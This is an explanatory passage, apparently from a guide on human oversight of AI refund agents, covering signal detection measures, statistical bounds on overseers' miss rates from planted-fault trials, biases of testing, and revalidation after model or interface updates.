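Testers should ask the situation awareness questions in separate runs, because stopping the task to ask them changes the timings and may alert the overseer. If she answers well but an observer thinks she had lost track of the situation, the testers need to find out why the two measures disagree before relying on either.

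Detection and false alarms belong together, because an overseer who pauses payments at every alarm catches every fault. Langer and colleagues cite an earlier paper of theirs that approaches oversight through signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to act. The ability is called sensitivity, or *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

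Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose that in the abnormal scenario the overseer pauses payments in 84% of the runs with a bad update and in 16% of the runs with a recall:

*d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 0.99 − (−0.99) ≈ 2*

A second overseer pauses in 98% of the faulty runs and 50% of the recalls. Her *d′* is 2.05 − 0, also about 2, so she is no better than the first overseer at recognising a fault but pauses more readily.

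Her approach may still suit the shop better. Suppose that a year brings four faults and 40 recalls, a missed fault costs $20,000 and a needless pause costs $500:

*first overseer: 4 × 16% × $20,000 + 40 × 16% × $500 = $16,000*

*second overseer: 4 × 2% × $20,000 + 40 × 50% × $500 = $11,600*

If an overseer can tell faults from recalls but pauses too rarely, the shop can change the procedure or assure her that nobody will blame her for a needless pause. If she has trouble telling them apart (a low *d′*), she needs better evidence, such as a recall notice beside the alarm.

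The same formula allows a rough comparison of two experiments from earlier sections. *d′* was about 3.1 when people looked for visible errors in short reasoning texts (Lim, Shin and Hong) and about 0.2 when people judged bare answers to hard exam questions (Palod and colleagues). These values pool many people and assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, so small differences between them would mean little.

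### How many trials are enough

Suppose that overseers face 60 planted faults and miss none. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%*

Sixty trials without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of almost one in 20. One miss in those trials would raise the upper bound to about 7.7%. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the shop would need 299 trials without a miss.

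The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If six overseers do ten trials each, someone who misses a certain kind of fault once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, where each person either catches everything or misses everything, the 60 trials are worth only six:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%*

The real bound is between 5% and 39%. Testing with more overseers and more kinds of fault would improve the evidence faster than running more repetitions with the same people.

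A full emergency scenario may take an hour, so few companies will run 299 of them. The shop could plant hundreds of errors in its daily samples, where each takes a few minutes to check, and keep the long scenarios for finding design faults. A single run can show that the alarm needs work if nobody hears it, but a few successful runs provide little evidence about how often it will fail.

### Why planted faults can flatter the design

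People in a test know that someone is watching. The NRC warns that they may try to excel, produce the results the testers seem to want, or favour the outcome they themselves prefer. Testers can also influence them with unintended hints.

Planted faults also occur more often than real ones. An overseer who meets ten in an afternoon of testing expects an eleventh, but in ordinary work she might see one wrong refund a week. The research on rare signals that Bainbridge and others describe suggests that she will detect a smaller share of faults when they are that rare. Designers also tend to plant the faults they have thought of, and may already have built a display for each one.

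Finally, tests seldom include the pressure to keep working. The NRC says companies should report the limitations of their tests, and gives the lack of conflicts between productivity and safety as an example. An operator who pauses real refunds during a holiday sale may get a call from the sales director, a pressure that is missing when the refunds are simulated.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Paid testers may care less than real staff, and a clumsy planted fault may look unlike anything an overseer would normally meet. So the shop shouldn't just subtract a fixed amount from its test results. It can make the tests more realistic by spreading a few planted errors over weeks of ordinary samples, drawing some from past incidents, and asking someone outside the design team to write new ones. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when.

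An organization that tests an overseer with planted errors can compare the results with how well she catches real ones. Each month, a second person could check a random set of refunds the overseer has reviewed. If the overseer catches 90% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones in these samples, the planted errors are too easy.

### Testing again after updates

A test result applies only to the interface, people and agent version tested. After a model update, the refund agents may make fewer but less obvious errors. If the shop has planted ten faults since the update and the overseer has caught them all, the upper bound on her miss rate with this version is about 26%, regardless of how well she did with the previous version.

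The NRC expects a new validation when a change to a plant alters people's tasks, makes them more demanding, or affects the interface in ways that could harm performance. Minor changes may not need one. This rule is harder to apply to software agents, because one new sentence in a prompt can change which claims they refuse. The shop could instead decide based on how a change affects the agents' decisions. The maintainer already runs the old and new versions on the same past claims before each release. If their decisions differ on more than a set share of claims, or if a new kind of error appears, the overseers get a new set of planted errors taken from the new version's mistakes.

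A change to the screen needs a different test because, as the NRC points out, habits from an old interface can interfere with the use of a new one. If the designers move the pause button, they should repeat the timed emergency scenario with overseers who have used the old screen for months, since new recruits won't reach for the button's old position.
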